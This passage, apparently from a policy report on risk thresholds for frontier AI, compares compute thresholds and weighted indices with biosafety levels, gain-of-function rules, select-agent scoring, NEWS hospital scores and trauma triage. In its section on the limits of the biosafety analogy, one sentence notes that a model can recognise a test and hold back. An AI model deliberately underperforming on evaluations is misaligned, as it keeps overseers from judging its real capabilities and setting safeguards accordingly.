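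An index can correct the errors Hooker describes if its weights are suitable. Suppose a regulator scores compute from 0 at 10²⁴ operations to 100 at 10²⁶ on a logarithmic scale, and also scores capability and reach out of 100. Elm's efficient model gets 45, 90 and 80. Oak, an older and clumsier model just above 10²⁶, gets 100, 40 and 10. With equal weights, Elm scores 72 and Oak 50, so a cut-off of 60 catches only Elm's more capable model, whereas a compute threshold of 10²⁶ would catch only Oak. But if the regulator puts 70% of the weight on compute and 15% on each of the others, Elm scores 57 and Oak 77.5, so the index also catches only Oak.

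Timing is the harder problem, because Elm's developer could not know its capability score until it had trained the model, or its reach until after release, and by then some duties would come too late. SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to prefer definitions that developers can apply early, that are simple, and that outsiders can verify. All three criteria favour a compute threshold over an index. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor commissioned before the law passed, describes compute as the most attractive of the cost-based thresholds, but says it is best combined with other metrics for most purposes.

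Later work has tested Hooker's idea of a moving threshold. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will exceed 10²⁶. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run so far would cover about 14 to 16 new models a year. That keeps the regulator's workload steady, but a model could escape regulation because a rival had trained a larger one, without becoming any less dangerous.

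In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for regulating developers instead of individual models, based on features such as a developer's total spending on AI research. This would reach a company like Elm, whose efficient model falls below every compute threshold, and would cover risks that arise inside a company before it releases a model. Anthropic's proposal also uses research spending, but only for developers already above its compute threshold, so it loses much of that advantage. A spending test alone, however, would miss a small company that cheaply modified a powerful open model and removed its safeguards.

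## Laboratory biosafety levels

Anthropic took the idea for its AI Safety Levels from the biosafety levels that laboratories use for work with dangerous microbes. Biologists have been deciding for decades how much containment a piece of work needs, using nearly every kind of rule for combining criteria.

### Levels for the work, groups for the microbe

A biosafety level is a package of working practices, safety equipment and building features. In the United States, the four levels come from *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, an advisory manual that CDC, the public health agency, first released in 1984.

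| Level | Typical microbes | Typical containment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not known to make healthy adults ill | Open bench, basic hygiene |
| 2 | Cause moderate disease, such as *Salmonella* | Restricted access, and safety cabinets for work that creates aerosols (fine airborne droplets) |
| 3 | Cause serious or fatal disease when inhaled, such as tuberculosis bacteria | All open work in cabinets, with air flowing into the room |
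| 4 | Often fatal and without a vaccine or treatment, such as Marburg virus | Sealed cabinets, or full-body suits with their own air supply |

Risk groups, also numbered 1 to 4, classify the microbe itself by how ill it makes people, how easily it spreads and whether doctors can treat it. Countries sometimes place the same microbe in different groups. *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) puts 12 of 309 infections in a mixed category because the microbe belonged to group 2 in some jurisdictions and group 3 in others.

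The danger of working with a microbe depends partly on what someone does with it, so a group 3 microbe does not always need a level 3 laboratory, even though the numbers match. CDC calls "protocol-driven risk assessment" the manual's core principle because no single document can cover every combination of risks and precautions. Assessors consider the microbe and the procedure, then choose a level and any extra precautions. Stony Brook University says they should also review that choice with a biosafety professional or committee, and check that the staff are proficient and the safety equipment works.

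The World Health Organization's *Laboratory biosafety manual, 4th edition*, recommends that laboratories balance safety measures against the actual risk, case by case. Every laboratory must meet a set of core requirements. A laboratory adds heightened control measures or maximum containment only where its risk assessment shows they are needed, according to ABSA International's *Summary of Changes to the World Health Organization Laboratory Biosafety Manual*.

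WHO defines likelihood as the potential for an exposure or a release, and consequence as the severity of the outcome if one occurs. Assessors combine the two in a small table.

| Consequence | Exposure unlikely | Possible | Likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Medium | High | Very high |
| Moderate | Low | Medium | High |
| Negligible | Very low | Low | Medium |

This is a weighted score with equal weights. If each scale runs from 0 to 2, the sum runs from 0 (very low) to 4 (very high). The usual weakness of a sum is that a high score on one scale offsets a low score on the other, so an unlikely catastrophe gets the same rating as a likely but trivial accident.

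### One microbe at two levels

*Brucella* bacteria, which people usually catch from livestock, cause a long-lasting fever. In its latest review of dangerous agents, explained in the Federal Register (2024), the US health department noted that the infection kills few patients, rarely spreads between people and can be treated. An assessor might therefore rate its consequence as moderate.

Testing a patient's blood serum for antibodies exposes staff to few bacteria, if any, so exposure is unlikely and the risk is low. Growing the bacteria in flasks and spinning them in a centrifuge produces huge numbers of them and can create aerosols. If this makes exposure likely, the risk is high, even though the microbe and its risk group are the same. The US manual therefore recommends level 2 for routine clinical specimens and level 3 for all work with cultures. It also recommends level 3 for birth tissue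 that may be infected, because the tissue can hold so many bacteria.

A hospital laboratory that cultures blood from a patient with an undiagnosed illness may grow *Brucella* at level 2 before staff know what it is. No rule for combining triggers prevents this, because staff learn that they need a higher level only after they have been exposed. Blacksell and colleagues found 28 *Brucella* infections among laboratory workers and attributed three-quarters of them to procedural errors, a category that includes sniffing a culture dish.

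### Single facts that settle the level

For most work, assessors judge the microbe, procedure, staff and building together, without fixed weights, but a few facts override that judgement. For example, growing Ebola virus requires level 4 however skilled the staff are. The US manual also requires level 4 for a microbe closely related to a level 4 agent until there is enough data to confirm or change the level. This rule-out standard applies only near the top of the scale, where underestimating the risk would do the most harm.

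Biosafety levels follow a nested rule. Certain microbes trigger maximum containment by themselves, and everything else goes to a joint judgement above a minimum that applies to everyone. A team's skill can influence the joint judgement, but it can't reduce the containment required for microbes that trigger the maximum.

### US policy on dangerous research

Biosafety levels govern how scientists contain a microbe. A separate US policy governs experiments that could make one more dangerous, and until 2025 it used an all-of trigger. Under the main category of the 2024 policy, research needed special oversight only if it used a listed agent, could reasonably be expected to produce one of nine listed outcomes (such as making the agent spread more easily), and reviewers judged that it raised serious concern about misuse. A second category covered pathogens that might cause a pandemic.

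That policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. The order called for a replacement policy within 120 days, but the replacement took more than 14 months.

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) drops the list of agents. The remaining rule requires any one of seven outcomes and possible serious harm to society. The outcomes include greater transmissibility, resistance to treatment and the revival of an extinct microbe. The harm could be to public health, farming, the economy, national security or the environment.

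The policy has two tiers. Agencies may not fund research that seeks one of the outcomes, achieves it or has a substantial risk of achieving it, if serious harm could follow. If the research only "could potentially" achieve one, an independent body must first confirm that it falls outside the ban. An outcome counts only if experts think it has more than a trivial chance of occurring.

Removing a condition from an all-of trigger reduces misses and adds false alarms. Suppose one condition is a list that covers 70% of dangerous projects and 20% of harmless ones, and reviewers find the other conditions met in 64% of dangerous projects and 2% of harmless ones. If being on the list is independent of meeting the other conditions within each group, removing the list raises the share of dangerous projects caught from 45% to 64% and the number of false alarms per 10,000 harmless projects from 40 to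 200.

Dropping the list also makes the policy depend more on its vaguest condition. A researcher can look up whether an agent is on a list, but whether an experiment "could result in significant negative societal consequences" is a matter of opinion. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter oversight, thinks the policy could turn out too lax or too strict, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall sees the policy as an attempt to chill all infectious disease research. Penalties add to the pressure on researchers, who can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years if they fail to recognise and report unexpected dangerous results.

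At the end of 2026 the United States is between two systems, with the 2025 suspension continuing until agencies have issued their guidance and set up the review mechanisms. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) gave mid-November as the new system's planned start, but some of the guidance is not due until 16 January 2027, the end of the 180 days the U.S. Government allowed for it.

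### Scoring the select agent list

The 2026 policy leaves in place another list, of "select agents", which are microbes and toxins that could severely threaten public health. Laboratories must register before they can keep them, and the most dangerous, called Tier 1, carry extra security duties. The health department must review its list at least every two years. *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation* (Pillai, Fruetel and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a weighted score could support that review.

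A team scored 73 pathogens from 0 to 10 on 15 criteria. Thirteen experts ranked the criteria by importance but disagreed too much for the team to use the exact order, so the team sorted the criteria into three groups.

| Weight | Criteria |
|---|---|
| 3 | Case fatality rate, ability to cause disease, severity of illness, rate of transmission, availability of treatments and vaccines |
| 2 | Ease of spreading it in an attack, ease of production, burden on health care, stability in air |
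| 1 | Stability in food, water or other materials, existing immunity, long-term effects, decontamination, vulnerable groups, ease of genetic manipulation |

A single total could hide a low score that should keep an agent off the list. The team invented test agents that plainly did not belong there, including one that caused only mild illness and no deaths but scored 10 on almost everything else. Its unweighted total was 114 out of 150, or 0.76. Real Tier 1 agents generally scored between 0.64 and 0.77, although the bacteria that make botulinum toxin scored only 0.44.

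Pillai and colleagues therefore split the total into two scores, one for how feasible an attack would be and one for its consequences, and required a pathogen to pass a threshold on both. This is an all-of trigger whose two conditions are weighted scores. They also built a logic tree, an all-of trigger with nine criteria, in which a low result on any one rules a pathogen out. If each criterion wrongly excluded 5% of dangerous pathogens, independently of the others, the tree would miss 37% of them.

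In practice, both methods rejected the same eight listed agents and accepted the rest. The team chose the score's thresholds after seeing how the listed agents scored, which weakens this agreement as evidence. The comparison also relies on the existing list being correct.

The grouping of the criteria affected whether borderline pathogens qualified. The team tried thousands of sets of weights, and an alternative grouping with three criteria at the top, three in the middle and nine at the bottom. H5N1 bird flu never qualified under the original grouping, but qualified in 67% of the trials under the alternative. The rate for the original SARS virus fell from 60% to 7%.

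When a score looked wrong to the experts, they usually corrected its inputs. For example, Japanese encephalitis kills 20–30% of patients in reported cases, but about 99% of infections cause no symptoms, so the team used a fatality rate of 0.2–0.3%. For pathogens with fewer than ten known cases, it limited the scores for severity and fatality, reasoning that hospitals mostly report the worst cases. This limit is statistically sensible, but it lets missing evidence lower a pathogen's score, whereas the level 4 rule for poorly understood relatives requires stricter containment when evidence is missing.

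Officials did not always follow the scores. Of the eight agents that both methods rejected, the health department removed only the three *Brucella* species in 2024. It kept the bacteria that make botulinum toxin in Tier 1, although it conceded in the Federal Register that they do not meet the Tier 1 standard, and nine of the 14 comments it received supported a downgrade. It decided that having different rules for the toxin and the bacteria would confuse laboratories and complicate inspections. The department also moved Nipah virus up to Tier 1, a change that the scores supported but nine of ten commenters opposed.

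### What is known about errors

Blacksell and colleagues counted 309 laboratory-acquired infections reported between 2000 and 2021, eight of them fatal. They sorted the infections by the microbe's risk group, not by the laboratory's biosafety level.

| Risk group | Share of infections |
|---|---|
| 2 | 81.2% |
| 2 or 3, depending on the country | 3.9% |
| 3 | 12.6% |
| 4 | 1.0% |
| None assigned | 1.3% |

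Group 2 microbes are not necessarily under-contained. Far more people work with them, and a single *Salmonella* outbreak among American students and laboratory staff accounts for 109 of the cases. But *Neisseria meningitidis* and *Salmonella*, which usually belong to group 2, caused four of the eight deaths.

Containment also fails at high biosafety levels. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* describes six SARS infections from laboratory escapes, five at level 3 and one, in Taiwan, at level 4. Procedural errors caused 69% of the infections in Blacksell's review, and a higher level prevents infection from such an error only if its extra barriers happen to catch the error.

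Clear cases of a wrongly chosen level are harder to find. One possible case is the death of a Chicago researcher in 2009 from a weakened strain of plague that was exempt from the select agent rules. The strain was weak because it could not easily take up iron, but the researcher turned out to have an inherited disorder that overloads the body with iron. The assessment of the microbe, though right for most people, was wrong for someone with this disorder.

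Calculating an error rate would require reliable counts of infections and of the work that produced them. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* finds every earlier list incomplete, partly because the underlying reports depend on self-reporting. Of Blacksell's 309 cases, 238 were in the United States, which may reflect better reporting more than worse safety. The amount of work is just as uncertain. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* notes that the United States had 1,362 level 3 laboratories in 2008, but that nobody knew the worldwide number.

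The same paper gives figures for American select agent work, where reporting is compulsory. Laboratories filed 639 release reports from 2004 to 2010, including 11 infections, and 10,639 people had approved access in 2010. If the number of people with access was the same every year, about 1.5 workers in 10,000 caught an infection each year. Even a perfect count of infections would not give the rule's miss rate, because an infection at level 2 is a miss only if the work warranted level 3. Comparing infections between levels would not show what each level prevents either, because riskier work gets stronger containment.

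False alarms leave even less of a record, since nobody can count the studies that scientists never began. The evidence is mainly complaints. All 37 comments on *Brucella* in 2024 supported taking it off the list. Commenters said the rules slowed work on vaccines and tests and discouraged people from entering the field. APHIS (2024), the US agency for animal and plant health, agreed that removing the barriers would advance such research. The commenters had an interest in lighter rules, but the disease's low death rate supports their case.

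The 2025 suspension drew similar complaints. About half of the 40 suspended projects concerned tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网, and critics point out that the disease spreads slowly and is treatable. To reduce both errors, the draft biosafety policy in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would cover all biohazards while "removing red tape for low-risk research".

### How far the comparison with AI goes

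The central idea that Anthropic borrowed is that more dangerous material calls for a stricter package of safeguards, and that people should settle what the package contains before they need it. This idea transfers well to AI, but in both fields nobody could specify every situation in advance. WHO therefore moved from fixed packages to case-by-case assessment, and Anthropic later replaced fixed levels for future models with argued cases.

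Biologists can usually look up how many infected people died, and they know a good deal about how a microbe spreads, but AI developers have no such case history for a new model. Unlike a microbe, a model can also recognise a test and hold back, or become more capable because someone has written better software for it.

A level 3 laboratory is designed to keep bacteria away from the public, whereas an AI company usually wants millions of people to use its model. The analogy therefore fits protecting a model's weights or an unreleased model much better than it fits public release.

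Another difference is that a laboratory normally chooses its biosafety level before work begins, whereas an AI developer may learn what a model can do only after training it. In this respect, AI development is closer to gain-of-function research, in which scientists also make something whose properties they can't fully predict. The 2026 policy requires those scientists to assess the possible results beforehand, to stop immediately if the work may have crossed into the banned category, and to notify the funding agency within 24 hours. An AI developer following the same approach would choose safeguards for a training run based on a forecast of the model's abilities, and halt the run if the model exceeded the forecast.

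## Hospital early warning scores

Hospital staff measure patients' vital signs several times a day and record who dies or collapses soon afterwards. Researchers can therefore apply an any-one trigger and a weighted score to the same patients and count each rule's errors. AI developers have no comparable set of dangerous and harmless models on which to test the two rules.

### Points, totals and single extreme signs

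The National Early Warning Score, or NEWS, is a weighted score for spotting hospital patients who are getting worse. The Royal College of Physicians, a British professional body for doctors, introduced it in 2012 and revised it as NEWS2 in 2017. Nurses measure six signs and give each one 0 to 3 points, depending on how far it is from normal. The Royal College of Physicians' *Chart 1* (2017) sets these bands:

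| Sign | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 12–20 | 9–11 | 21–24 | 8 or fewer, 25 or more |
| Oxygen saturation | 96% or more | 94–95% | 92–93% | 91% or less |
| Systolic blood pressure | 111–219 | 101–110 | 91–100 | 90 or less, 220 or more |
| Pulse | 51–90 | 41–50, 91–110 | 111–130 | 40 or less, 131 or more |
| Consciousness | Alert | – | – | Newly confused or less than alert |
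| Temperature (°C) | 36.1–38.0 | 35.1–36.0, 38.1–39.0 | 39.1 or more | 35.0 or less |

A patient on extra oxygen gets 2 more points, so the highest possible total is 20. NEWS2 has a second oxygen scale for some patients with chronic lung disease.

The Royal College of Physicians' *Chart 4* (2017) links the total score to a response. At 1 to 4, a nurse assesses the patient and decides whether to do more. At 5, the nurse immediately informs the medical team, requests an urgent assessment and repeats the measurements at least hourly. At 7, a team with critical care skills makes an emergency assessment, and staff monitor the patient continuously.

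If any single sign scores 3, the medical team must review the patient and staff must measure the signs hourly, even if the total is only 3 or 4. The rule for a doctor's review is therefore nested, because either a total of at least 5 or a single sign at 3 triggers it. Staff who are worried about a patient can also call for help at any total.

Two invented patients, both alert and breathing ordinary air, show what the extra rule does.

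| Sign | Amir | Beth |
|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 18 (0 points) | 22 (2 points) |
| Oxygen saturation | 97% (0) | 95% (1) |
| Systolic blood pressure | 88 (3) | 118 (0) |
| Pulse | 95 (1) | 98 (1) |
| Temperature | 36.8 (0) | 37.4 (0) |
| Total | 4 | 4 |

The total alone would leave both patients with the nurse, but the extra rule sends a doctor to Amir only. If Beth's temperature rose to 38.4, her total would reach 5 and she would need an urgent assessment too. The extra rule makes sense if Amir is in clearly more danger than Beth is now, and about as much as she would be with a total of 5.

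### What a single 3 adds to the total

Jarvis, Kovacs and colleagues tested this in *Aggregate National Early Warning Score (NEWS) values are more important* (2015), using records from Portsmouth Hospitals, an NHS trust in southern England. The records included 942,887 sets of vital signs from 45,678 hospital stays in 2010 and 2011. At the time, Portsmouth required staff to call for help only at a total of 6 or more, so the single-3 rule had not already changed the care of patients like Amir.

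The researchers checked whether each set preceded a death, a cardiac arrest or an unplanned move to intensive care within 24 hours. To give every stay equal weight, they drew one set at random from each stay and repeated the draw 10,000 times. The table gives the odds of each outcome relative to the odds at a total of 5, with 95% intervals for the combined outcome.

| Total | Any of the three | Death | Cardiac arrest | Intensive care |
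|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 (0.79–1.22) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4, with a single 3 | 0.54 (0.32–0.79) | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| 4, without | 0.41 (0.27–0.55) | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| 3, with a single 3 | 0.25 (0.14–0.37) | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 3, without | 0.20 (0.14–0.27) | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

Patients like Amir did slightly worse than patients like Beth, but the difference could have been chance. Both groups did much better than patients with a total of 5. One more point on the total roughly doubled the odds of a bad outcome, while a single 3 multiplied them by only about 1.3, so an extreme sign was worth less than half a point. The extra rule adds two points for the same sign by treating a total of 3 as a 5.

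The rule also added to doctors' workload. Calling a doctor only at totals of 5 or more would have meant 220 calls a day and caught 2.99 bad outcomes a day, or 93.6% of them. With the single-3 rule, calls rose to 307 and outcomes caught to 3.08, or 96.3%. Doctors would have had 40% more calls to catch 3% more outcomes. The total alone needed about 74 calls for each outcome caught, while each additional outcome caught with the single-3 rule took nearly 1,000.

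Those detection rates are high because a patient counted as caught if any set of observations in the 24 hours before the outcome would have triggered a call. When one set was chosen at random from each stay, the total score alone caught 70.5% of outcomes and the combined rule caught 75.2%. The combined rule also raised the share of sets that triggered a call from 7.5% to 11.3%.

The history of NEWS explains much of this. The Royal College's group adapted an earlier score, whose designers wanted the total to predict death within 24 hours. Those designers did not intend the 3-point bands to mark danger from one sign alone. The Royal College's group added the single-3 rule later, by consensus. Temperature was the only sign for which the rule was statistically justified. Patients at 35.0°C or less had a significantly higher risk of cardiac arrest than patients with a total of 5, but such temperatures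 were rare.

The study may understate the danger of a single extreme sign. Portsmouth staff could call for help whenever they were worried, and a blood pressure of 88 is more worrying than three slightly odd readings. If patients like Amir got more help, fewer of them would have died. Jarvis and colleagues acknowledge this but could not measure it. Some of them had helped develop the earlier score, and some had a financial interest in the company behind the software that recorded the signs.

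A study at a different hospital, in Birmingham, had similar results. *Evaluation of NEWS2 response thresholds in a retrospective observational study* (Pankhurst, Sapey and colleagues, 2022) used the first NEWS2 score from each day of a patient's stay. Of the 258,678 scores, 580 were followed within 24 hours by a death or an unplanned move to intensive care.

| Rule for calling a doctor | Sensitivity | Specificity | Alerts per 100 patients a day | Alerts per outcome caught |
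|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total of 5 or more | 46.2% | 94.8% | 5.3 | 52 |
| Total of 5 or more, or a single 3 | 49.7% | 91.7% | 8.4 | 76 |
| Total of 4 or more | 54.8% | 89.9% | 10.2 | 84 |

Sensitivity was lower than in Portsmouth partly because Pankhurst and colleagues left out patients with a decision against resuscitation, who accounted for most deaths on the wards.

The last row supports a comparison that is not in the Portsmouth study. Adding the single-3 rule produced 8,040 more alerts and caught 20 more outcomes, or about 400 alerts for each extra outcome. Lowering the cut-off to 4 produced 12,691 more alerts and caught 50 more outcomes, or about 250 for each. A hospital willing to accept more alerts would probably do better to lower the cut-off than to add the rule, although 20 outcomes is a small number to judge by.

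### Emergency-team criteria against NEWS

Some hospitals, especially in Australia and the United States, use only an any-one trigger. Staff call a medical emergency team as soon as one vital sign passes a limit, such as a pulse above 140 or a systolic blood pressure below 90. In *A Comparison of the Ability of the Physiologic Components*, Smith, Prytherch and colleagues (2016) applied 44 published sets of these criteria, and NEWS, to 2,245,778 sets of vital signs from Portsmouth. They used the same three outcomes as the earlier study.

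The sets of criteria caught between 19.6% and 71.2% of the outcomes, and their specificity ranged from 71.5% to 98.5%. The table compares three of them with the nearest NEWS cut-offs. The loose set includes a pulse above 120 and a blood pressure below 100, the standard set a pulse above 130 and a pressure below 90, and the strict set a pulse above 140 and a pressure below 80. The last column is calculated from the other two and the share of observation sets that preceded an outcome, which was 0.9%.

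| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity | Alerts per 100 sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single signs, loose limits | 71.2% | 71.5% | 29 |
| NEWS of 4 or more | 76.1% | 85.1% | 15 |
| NEWS of 5 or more | 66.8% | 91.4% | 9 |
| Single signs, standard limits | 42.4% | 95.3% | 5 |
| NEWS of 6 or more | 56.0% | 95.2% | 5 |
| Single signs, strict limits | 32.7% | 97.4% | 3 |
| NEWS of 7 or more | 44.5% | 97.4% | 3 |

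With the same number of alerts, NEWS caught 12 to 14 percentage points more of the outcomes. It did better than the loose criteria on both measures with about half the alerts. None of the 44 sets did better than NEWS on any outcome at a comparable alert rate. A hospital can also move the NEWS cut-off to suit its staffing and set different responses at scores of 5 and 7, whereas emergency-team criteria only determine whether the team is called.

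This comparison favours NEWS in one respect, because its predecessor was developed in Portsmouth. Smith and colleagues also left out the emergency-team criteria that are not vital signs. The most important of these is staff concern, which causes a large share of team calls, but hospitals with NEWS use it too. Threatened airways and seizures account for only about 2% and 0.6% of calls.

### A different result in an emergency department

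Engebretsen, Bogstrand and colleagues (2020) reached a less one-sided result in *NEWS2 versus a single-parameter system to identify critically ill medical patients*. They studied 1,586 patients whom staff at an Oslo emergency department had already judged potentially critically ill. The hospital called a team when any one sign was extreme, such as more than 40 breaths a minute or an oxygen saturation below 85%.

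The study's totals and odds ratios are detailed enough to calculate sensitivity and specificity for two outcomes: critical care given in the department, such as putting in a breathing tube, and death in hospital or within 30 days.

| Rule | Patients flagged | Critical care: sensitivity and specificity | Death: sensitivity and specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo's single-sign criteria | 31% | 54% and 83% | 51% and 71% |
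| NEWS2 of 7 or more | 41% | 64% and 72% | 73% and 62% |
| NEWS2 of 5 or more | 59% | 83% and 55% | 87% and 44% |

NEWS2 predicted death better than the single-sign criteria did. The two were about equally good at predicting critical care, but one missed more patients and the other raised more false alarms. After adjusting for age, other illnesses and whether a team attended, Engebretsen and colleagues found that the single-sign criteria were more strongly linked to critical care, while a NEWS2 total of 5 or more was more strongly linked to admission to intensive care. They suggested keeping the criteria and considering that total as an additional trigger.

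The Oslo patients help explain the disagreement with Portsmouth. Half of them had a NEWS2 total of 6 or more on arrival, so a high total distinguished the sickest less well than it would on an ordinary ward. Many probably had one failing organ, which limits the total but can still need immediate treatment. An any-one trigger suits this concentrated kind of danger better than a sum does. Oslo's limits for breathing, oxygen and temperature were also far more extreme than the bands that earn 3 points in NEWS2.

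The single-sign rule's success may be partly circular, because meeting a criterion brought a team to the bedside, and a team already there may start more treatment. Adjusting for the team's presence reduces this problem but may not remove it.

### Too many alerts

False alerts take up people's time. In the Smith study, bad outcomes were so rare that only about one in seven alerts at a NEWS total of 7 came before one, and about one in fifteen at a total of 5.

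Measuring patients repeatedly produces more alerts. The Birmingham patients had their vital signs measured 4.5 times a day on average. If every total of 5 or more produced an alert, there would be 37.6 alerts a day per 100 patients. The single-3 rule would raise that to 52.9, an increase of 41%, which is almost the same as in Portsmouth. Even if staff responded only once a day to each patient and each response took an hour, Pankhurst and colleagues estimate that a hospital would need 2.6 full-time clinicians per 100 patients without the single-3 rule and 4.0 with it. They worry that these clinicians would be taken from ordinary ward rounds. More than half of the bad outcomes followed a first daily score below 5, so staff had to find those patients some other way.

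NEWS2 also keeps alerting for patients whose vital signs are abnormal but stable, such as someone who always breathes fast. Joshi, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration*, describe how staff come to discount such alerts or respond to them late. At their hospital in Wigan, only 16% of alerts at a NEWS2 total of 7 or more were correct. They built a more complex weighted score from vital signs, blood tests, frailty and changes over the previous 12 hours, and 60% of its most serious "red" alerts were correct. Some of that gain probably comes from the cut-off, which they set high to reduce false alarms.

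### Why a good prediction may save nobody

A score's discrimination is its ability to separate patients who will deteriorate from those who will not. In the Smith study, a set of vital signs picked at random from those that preceded a bad outcome had a higher NEWS total than one picked from those that did not about 88% of the time, counting ties as half. That is good discrimination, but it measures only how well the score warns of deterioration, not what happens after the warning.

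An alert saves a life only if staff notice it, send someone with the right skills, work out what is wrong and have a treatment that still works. Suppose a score flags 73% of patients who would otherwise die, staff respond in time to half of those alerts, and treatment saves one in five of the patients they reach. The system then prevents 0.73 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 7.3% of deaths. Flagging 80% of these patients would raise this only to 8%, while responding in time to 80% of the original alerts would raise it to 11.7%.

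Holland and Kellett (2023), in *The United Kingdom's National Early Warning Score*, compare NEWS to a fire alarm, which people should judge by the fires it helps put out, not by how many burnt buildings it predicted. When staff rescue a patient after an alert, the records show a false alarm, so a score can look worse because it worked. A very high total may predict death well because it comes too late for staff to prevent the death. Some treatments, such as clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke, need to start well before the total reaches 5.

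The evidence that early warning scores save lives is weak. Scott, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)*, reviewed 20 studies that compared care with and without NEWS. In 11 of them combined, the odds of death were 21% lower with NEWS (odds ratio 0.79, 95% interval 0.66 to 0.94). But the improvement came from studies that compared a hospital before and after it adopted the score, when other things may have changed too. The one randomised trial and the two studies with separate comparison groups found no difference. Without the studies that had appeared only as conference abstracts, the odds ratio was 0.91 (interval 0.78 to 1.07), which is consistent with no effect.

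The largest study, of 13 million UK patients, had an odds ratio of 1.0001. It compared NEWS with other warning systems rather than with no system, so it suggests only that the choice of system mattered little. The review found no evidence that NEWS harmed patients. Deaths fell more where hospitals introduced NEWS as part of a package, often with a standard way of calling a response team. Scott and colleagues think poor follow-up may explain the disappointing results elsewhere, since staff often depart from the protocol and some lack the confidence to call a senior colleague.

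None of these studies isolated the single-3 rule. The Portsmouth and Birmingham results show that it finds few additional patients, but not how many of those patients a doctor could save.

### The case for keeping the single-sign rule

The Royal College of Physicians kept the rule in its 2017 report, *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2*. According to the report, the original group did not want staff to ignore an extreme sign because the total was too low, although it expected that combination to be very unusual. In Portsmouth, the combination occurred in one of every 26 sets of signs.

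A table of average risks can hide a rare illness that disturbs only one sign. If one in 50 patients who scored 3 on a single sign had such an illness, the average would mostly reflect the other 49. The signs are also not all alike, as low temperature shows. New confusion has scored 3 points since 2017, but the Portsmouth data provide little evidence about it because they recorded only whether patients were alert or responded to voice or pain. Jarvis and colleagues add that doctors can more easily find and treat a problem in one organ than several subtle ones, so an alert for a single extreme sign may do more good than its low risk suggests. But Holland and Kellett point out that such a sign can have a harmless cause, as when pain or anxiety makes the pulse race.

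The rule is also simple, and it doesn't depend on a total that could be missing or wrong. A nurse who sees a blood pressure of 88 can call a doctor without measuring or adding anything else. Engebretsen and colleagues had to leave out 1,134 of 2,720 eligible patients, many because a missing vital sign made it impossible to calculate NEWS2. This advantage matters most where people have little time to measure and add, as at the scene of an injury. It matters less on a ward with electronic records, where software can do the adding and readings may be nearly complete. In Wigan, fewer than 0.05% of readings were missing for most vital signs.

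A hospital can keep some of this protection with fewer alerts. *Chart 2* (2017) from the Royal College of Physicians already rates a single 3 as a "low–medium" risk, below a total of 5. Jarvis and colleagues suggest measuring patients with a single 3 more often without automatically calling a doctor. They also suggest moving the limit for each sign to the point where that sign alone carries as much risk as a total of 5. The same principle would suit an override on an AI developer's weighted score, such as the one for Heron's quiz, but the developer would have to guess where that point lies.

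An extreme sign can also help decide cases near a cut-off. According to the medical reference site Primary Care Notebook, patients with suspected sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, are at high risk if their NEWS2 total is 7 or more, or if it is 5 or 6 and they have a single extreme sign. The sign makes up for at most two missing points, and only when the total is already worrying.

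## Triage of injured patients by ambulance crews

An ambulance crew at the scene of an injury usually decides once, within minutes, whether to drive to an ordinary hospital or to a trauma centre, which keeps surgeons and equipment ready for severe injuries. Ward nurses, by contrast, measure a patient again within hours and can correct an early mistake. Ambulance crews in the United States choose between the two kinds of hospital using a checklist that works as an any-one trigger.

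### Two lists and no total

The American College of Surgeons' *National Guideline for the Field Triage of Injured Patients* has a red list of high-risk criteria and a yellow list of moderate-risk ones. The College still presents the 2021 revision as its guideline.

| List | Kind of criterion | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Injury patterns | Stab wound to the chest, suspected pelvic fracture, bleeding that needs a tourniquet |
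| Red | Mental status and vital signs | Inability to follow commands, systolic blood pressure below 90 (below 110 from age 65), more than 29 breaths a minute |
| Yellow | How the injury happened | Fall of more than 10 feet, ejection from a car, death of another passenger |
| Yellow | Crew judgement | Low fall with a significant blow to the head in a young child or older adult, use of blood thinners, suspected child abuse |

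A patient who meets any one red criterion should go to the highest-level trauma centre that the region's geography allows. A patient who meets any one yellow criterion but no red ones should preferably go to a trauma centre too, though it need not be the highest level. The guideline therefore has two any-one triggers, and the weaker signs lead to the less demanding duty.

Crews have little time and few instruments, so a rule must be easy to use. *National guideline for the field triage of injured patients* (Newgard, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) explains that earlier versions took crews through four steps, which proved too complex in the field. The expert panel for the 2021 revision also tried to limit the arithmetic in the new criteria. Pulse divided by systolic blood pressure warns of shock when it exceeds 1, so crews only have to check whether the pulse is the larger number. The panel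 rejected a version adjusted for children's ages because crews could not feasibly calculate it. It did add one simple calculation for children under 10, a blood pressure limit of 70 plus twice the child's age in years.

With an any-one trigger, a crew that finds a stab wound to the chest can stop checking and drive, whereas a crew using a weighted score has to take every reading. But *Development and validation of a novel prediction model*, the design paper for a Dutch triage study, warns that such simplification reduces accuracy.

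### An error budget set in advance

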